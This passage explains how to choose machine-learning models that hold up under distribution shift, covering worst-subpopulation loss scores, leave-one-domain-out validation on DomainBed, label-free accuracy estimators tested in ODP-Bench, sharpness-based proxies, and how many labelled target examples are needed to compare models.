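To calculate WGA, a developer must first list the groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* proposes a score that requires only a set of attributes Z, such as age, race or location, and a minimum size α. The score is the highest average loss of any subpopulation that differs from the rest in Z and makes up at least a fraction α of the data. The attributes can be continuous, and the developer does not have to decide in advance which combinations of them matter.

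Let μ(Z) be the model's expected loss on examples with attributes Z. The score is then

W_α = average of μ(Z) over the share α of the data where μ(Z) is highest

or, in a form that is easier to compute,

W_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] }

The best η is the cut-off that separates the worst share α from the rest. If Z is the group label and α is no larger than the worst group's share of the data, W_α equals the worst group's loss. With a larger α, the score also includes examples from the next-worst groups, so it resembles top-three accuracy. The most pessimistic choice is to let Z include the whole input and its label, because any set of difficult examples then counts as a subpopulation.

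Nobody can observe μ(Z) directly, because a validation set may contain only one patient with a given age, race and medical history. The method therefore has two steps:

1. On one part of the validation data, fit a second model that predicts the classifier's loss from Z.
2. On the other part, find the share α of examples with the highest predicted loss and average those predictions. Then add the average amount by which the actual losses of these examples exceed the predicted ones.

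The procedure repeats both steps with the parts swapped and averages the results. The correction in the second step matters because the second model's predictions may be wrong.

Here is an invented case with ten validation examples and two classifiers. The predicted losses, from lowest to highest, are:

- Model A: 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.8, 2.6
- Model B: 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4

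| | Average of all ten | Worst five (α = 0.5) | Worst two (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.78 | 1.28 | 2.20 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 1.08 | 1.30 |

Model A has the lower average loss, but model B does better on the worst half and the worst fifth. If the actual losses of model A's worst two examples were 2.0 and 3.0, the correction would add 0.3 and raise its score at α = 0.2 to 2.50. A developer can also set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation for which the model stays within it. With a limit of 1.3 and the uncorrected figures, model B is acceptable for any subpopulation of at least 20% of the data, and model A only for those of at least about half.

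The developer still has to choose α. For a dataset of 4,788 patients taking warfarin, the paper suggests 5%, the share of the smallest racial group aged 50 or over. Warfarin is a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients. Four types of model that predict the dose had similar losses at every α, so the score gave no reason to prefer a complicated model to linear regression. The loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average, which should concern doctors whichever model they use.

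### Four models on the satellite images

The same paper tests the score on FMoW, whose later images from Africa caused the large drop in worst-region accuracy described earlier. It compares four networks using only ID validation images. Three were pretrained on ImageNet: a DenseNet trained by ERM, a DenseNet trained by invariant risk minimisation (IRM), and a DPN-68. IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, combines the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning. Accuracies are in per cent.

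| Model | ID accuracy | ID loss | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy, Africa | OOD loss, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61 | 2.78 | 56 | 38 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ERM | 61 | 2.78 | 53 | 33 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59 | 2.44 | 51 | 31 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61 | 2.75 | 53 | 31 | 5.61 |

The models have nearly the same ID accuracy, and DenseNet IRM has the lowest average ID loss. CLIP WiSE-FT has the best tail average when Z covers all the recorded information, such as location and weather, and its lead grows as α shrinks. In Africa, CLIP WiSE-FT had the highest accuracy, 7 points above DenseNet IRM.

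This is weak evidence for the score. With four models and one shift, a random choice would pick the best model a quarter of the time. The best model also had far more pretraining data than the others, and earlier work had reported gains from CLIP on FMoW. A developer who preferred the model with the broadest pretraining would have made the same choice. A better test would compare many models with the same pretraining. The three ImageNet models are not enough for this, since their accuracies in Africa are within 2 points of each other.

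The theory doesn't cover this shift either, because W_α limits the loss only on new mixtures of the attribute combinations in the validation data, and images from 2016–2018 belong to none of those combinations. Africa was also one of the easier regions in the earlier images, so the worst share of the validation data probably did not consist mainly of African images. If the result is more than luck, it is probably because a model with very high losses on some familiar images also tends to do badly on unfamiliar ones.

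### Leaving a domain out of training

A developer with data from several hospitals or years can imitate a shift by training without one of them and validating on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared this rule with two others on DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each contain several domains. PACS, for example, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The rules were:

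- Training-domain validation: hold back some images from every training domain, pool them, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the pool.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation: for each hyperparameter setting, train one model without each training domain in turn and test it on the missing domain. Choose the setting with the highest average accuracy, then retrain on all the domains.
- Oracle selection: choose by accuracy on held-back images from the test domain.

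Leaving domains out takes more computation: with three training domains and 20 settings, it requires 60 training runs and a final retraining, compared with 20 runs for training-domain validation. The full study, with nine training methods and three repetitions, required training 45,900 networks. The rule also assumes that the training and test domains come from the same population of domains, which is similar to the earlier assumption that hospitals are drawn at random.

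The table gives the OOD accuracy of ERM in per cent, averaged over the choice of test domain.

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
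| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

(The oracle can lose slightly because it had access only to the last checkpoint of each run.)

Leave-one-domain-out validation never beat the simpler rule for ERM. Its mean accuracy was 3.2 points lower, but only 0.8 points lower without Coloured MNIST. On that dataset it gave an accuracy of 34.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. The link between colour and label differs between domains and reverses in one of them, so accuracy on the held-out domain can be a poor predictor of accuracy on the next. Validating on a held-out hospital could mislead a developer in the same way if its X-rays contain the usual shortcut and those from the next hospital reverse it.

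Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that the DomainBed comparison was too noisy to settle the question, because 20 random settings are too few to tune a deep network. They trained linear classifiers, mostly on fixed features from a pretrained network, so they had only one setting to tune, the strength of the penalty on large weights. Validation on a missing domain gave higher accuracy in 8 of 11 comparisons, by as much as 6.6 points on Terra Incognita (45.4% against 38.8%), and lower accuracy in the other three, by at most 0.2 points. It usually led to a stronger penalty.

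Their explanation is that a model can overfit to its training domains as well as to individual examples. Suppose there are n training domains with m examples each, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

expected loss on new domains ≤ average training loss + 2R(mn) + 2R(n) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where R measures how flexible the class of models is for a given sample size. Collecting more images from the same domains does not shrink the terms that depend on n alone. This explains why a simpler model may do better on new domains, but the bound is far too loose to certify one. With three domains and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is about 2.4, although the loss can't exceed 1. It takes about 1,660 domains to bring that term down to 0.1.

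Li and colleagues also found that the best penalty for accuracy in the worst held-out domain was close to the best one for average accuracy. This is encouraging for a developer who cares about the worst hospital, but they used test data to find both penalties, and their groups were whole domains. Neither study tested whether selecting models by WGA across the groups within a domain missing from training would lead to a better choice.

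Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, raises two problems with the DomainBed procedure. Researchers may have used earlier test results to narrow the range of hyperparameters, which would leak test information into every selection rule. The procedure also allows different settings for each test domain, but a developer has to choose one model for all the places where it will run.

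### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled target data are often easy to get. A hospital, for example, has its own X-rays before anyone labels them. Several methods use such data to estimate a model's accuracy on the target distribution. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) chooses a confidence level so that the share of validation examples above it equals the model's validation accuracy, then uses the share of target examples above that level as its estimate. Agreement bases its estimate on how often pairs of models give the same answer. Confidence optimal transport (COT) compares the model's predicted labels on the target data with the true labels in the validation set, and predicts lower accuracy the more the two distributions differ.

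In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The table shows a selection of the results. CIFAR-10-C contains artificially corrupted images, such as blurred ones.

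| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | COT | Average of ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.746 |
| NICO++ | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.844 | 0.705 |
| FMoW | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.681 | 0.435 |
| CivilComments | 0.806 | 0.818 | −0.350 | 0.115 |
| Waterbirds | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.960 | 0.059 |
| CelebA | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.922 | 0.042 |
| CheXpert | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.786 | −0.248 |

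(The averages include one method, MDE, whose scores seem to run in the opposite direction. Reversing them would raise the average on CIFAR-10-C to 0.912 but leave the averages on Waterbirds and CelebA close to zero.)

For the last three datasets, the test set was a single group that earlier work had identified as the worst, such as waterbirds on land or blond men. These cases matter most for WGA, and the methods mostly fail on them. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the models are overconfident. A network that has linked blond hair with women will confidently classify a blond man as not blond. A method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy then gives its highest scores to some of the worst models.

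The strongly negative figures for COT have a simpler cause. Every bird in the Waterbirds test group is a waterbird, compared with about 22% of the birds in the validation set. A perfect model would answer "waterbird" every time, and COT would treat this as a large shift in the labels and predict low accuracy. A model that got 78% of the group wrong would match the validation proportions, so COT would predict high accuracy. This failure comes from testing on one class at a time, and real target data would usually contain both classes.

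That can't explain all the failures. As a control, the researchers tested five methods on PACS, one object category at a time, without a strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.637 to 0.786, depending on the category. For the same methods, the average was 0.294 on Waterbirds, 0.283 on CelebA and −0.498 on CheXpert. Each of these three averages is based on only 30 models (five training runs for each of six combinations of network and pretraining), so the exact values are uncertain. But the difference from PACS is large, which suggests that the spurious correlation is a main cause.

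On FMoW, ATC ranked the models almost perfectly by average accuracy on the later images, but average accuracy on the earlier images already predicts that ranking well. WGA is also hard to estimate from unlabelled data when the groups depend on the labels. A developer can sort unlabelled satellite images by region, but can't pick out the waterbirds on land without knowing which birds are waterbirds. Yu and colleagues could test on that group because the dataset's labels had identified it.

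### Signals from the trained network

If validation scores no longer rank models correctly, a developer might look for signs of poor generalisation in the networks themselves. A popular idea is that a model generalises better if its training loss stays low when its weights change slightly. If the loss instead rises steeply, the model is called sharp. Sharpness is usually measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested this measure and their own proxy, which takes less compute. To calculate the proxy, they average the squared output of the network's hidden units over each batch of training examples, then take the highest average across batches. Low values are meant to indicate good generalisation.

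The tasks came from biology, and the models predicted a number instead of a class. In each repetition, the researchers trained 48 small networks with different settings and applied every selection rule to the same 48. The tests covered four main kinds of shift:

- Lipophilicity, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, with new molecular structures in the test data but not in the validation data.
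- The activity of variants of amylase, an enzyme, with mutations at positions far from those in training.
- The fitness of variants of a protein's core, where every test variant was fitter than the fittest variant in training.
- The response of cancer cells to drugs that were absent from training.

The table gives the median squared error on the test data, so lower is better. It excludes networks in which more than half the hidden units had stopped responding. "Rank correlation" compares the models' validation and test losses.

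| Task | Rank correlation | Chosen by validation | Chosen by proxy | Chosen by sharpness | Random choice | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity | 0.72 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.535 | 0.477 |
| Amylase | 0.01 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 2.51 | 1.47 |
| Protein core | −0.10 | 22.92 | 22.81 | 25.33 | 23.05 | 20.58 |
| Drug response | 0.19 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Choosing by validation score remained useful for lipophilicity despite the new structures. On the other three tasks it was little better than choosing at random, and on amylase slightly worse, although much better models were available (see the oracle column). Signals from the networks did not solve this problem. On the protein core, choosing the least sharp network was clearly worse than choosing at random, and adding the proxy to the validation score also made the result significantly worse. The proxy's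 advantage on amylase was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.108).

Before the researchers excluded the failed networks, the proxy seemed to work very well on amylase, beating validation in all 20 repetitions. But in the networks it selected, typically 99.8% of the hidden units had stopped responding, and the output was almost the same for every enzyme. Always predicting the training average happened to give a low squared error under this shift, but it is useless for finding a better enzyme. WGA is less vulnerable to this failure because, if the groups cover every class, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input has a WGA of zero.

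On the molecular tasks, the proxy was weakly correlated (0.16 to 0.35) with the generalisation gap, which is test loss minus training loss. But even if the gap were measured perfectly, the model with the smallest gap might not have the lowest test loss, because test loss also depends on training loss. For example, a model with a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.30 has a test loss of 0.40, while a model with a training loss of 0.30 and a gap of only 0.15 has a test loss of 0.45.

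Nagarsekar and colleagues conclude that such measures should serve only as additional diagnostics until one of them chooses models better than validation does. They limit this conclusion to the small networks and selection rules they tested, and they measured average error rather than worst-group error. The chest X-ray result, where models that encoded less about the patient had smaller gaps at other hospitals, is more hopeful, perhaps because that measure concerns the groups directly.

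### A small labelled sample from the target

The most direct remedy is to label some target data. DomainBed's oracle results, which come from selecting models on a fifth of the test domain and measuring accuracy on the rest, give an idea of the possible gain. Compared with training-domain validation, oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy by 6.5 points on Coloured MNIST and 5.5 on Terra Incognita, but by at most 1.4 on the other datasets. It raised IRM's accuracy on Coloured MNIST much more, from 51.8% to 70.2%. The search had produced IRM models that relied less on colour, but they would not have been chosen under either realistic selection rule.

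How many labels a developer needs depends on how often the models disagree. Suppose two models have the same worst group, with true accuracies of 85% and 80%, and the developer tests both on the same n examples. Let b be the share that only the better model gets right and c the share that only the weaker one gets right, so that b − c = 0.05. The measured difference has

standard error = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

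The better model comes out ahead with 95% probability when the true difference is 1.645 standard errors, which gives

n = 1.645² × (b + c − 0.0025) / 0.05²

The table gives approximate numbers of examples for three levels of disagreement. The last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

| Only the better model right | Only the weaker model right | 90% chance of choosing correctly | 95% chance of choosing correctly | Significant difference |
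|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 45 | 75 | 220 |
| 10% | 5% | 95 | 160 | 470 |
| 17% | 12% | 190 | 310 | 910 |

In the last row, the models' errors are independent. Two checkpoints from one training run will be closer to the first row. The numbers are per group, so with four groups and moderate disagreement, a 95% chance requires about 640 labelled examples in total. A developer can save labels by starting with a few dozen per group and then labelling mainly in the groups where either model does badly.

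Finding examples from rare groups takes a lot of work. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA images, so a random sample would need nearly 18,000 images to include 160 of them. If the groups are hospitals or regions, the developer can sample each one directly. If the groups depend on the label, someone has to find the examples first, and searching with the model's own predictions would tend to miss the images the model gets wrong.

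As with a validation set, choosing between two models takes fewer labels than estimating the accuracy of either one. With 160 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval is about plus or minus 6 points. A hospital could use that sample to pick the better of two models and still not know whether the chosen model meets a minimum standard of 80%.
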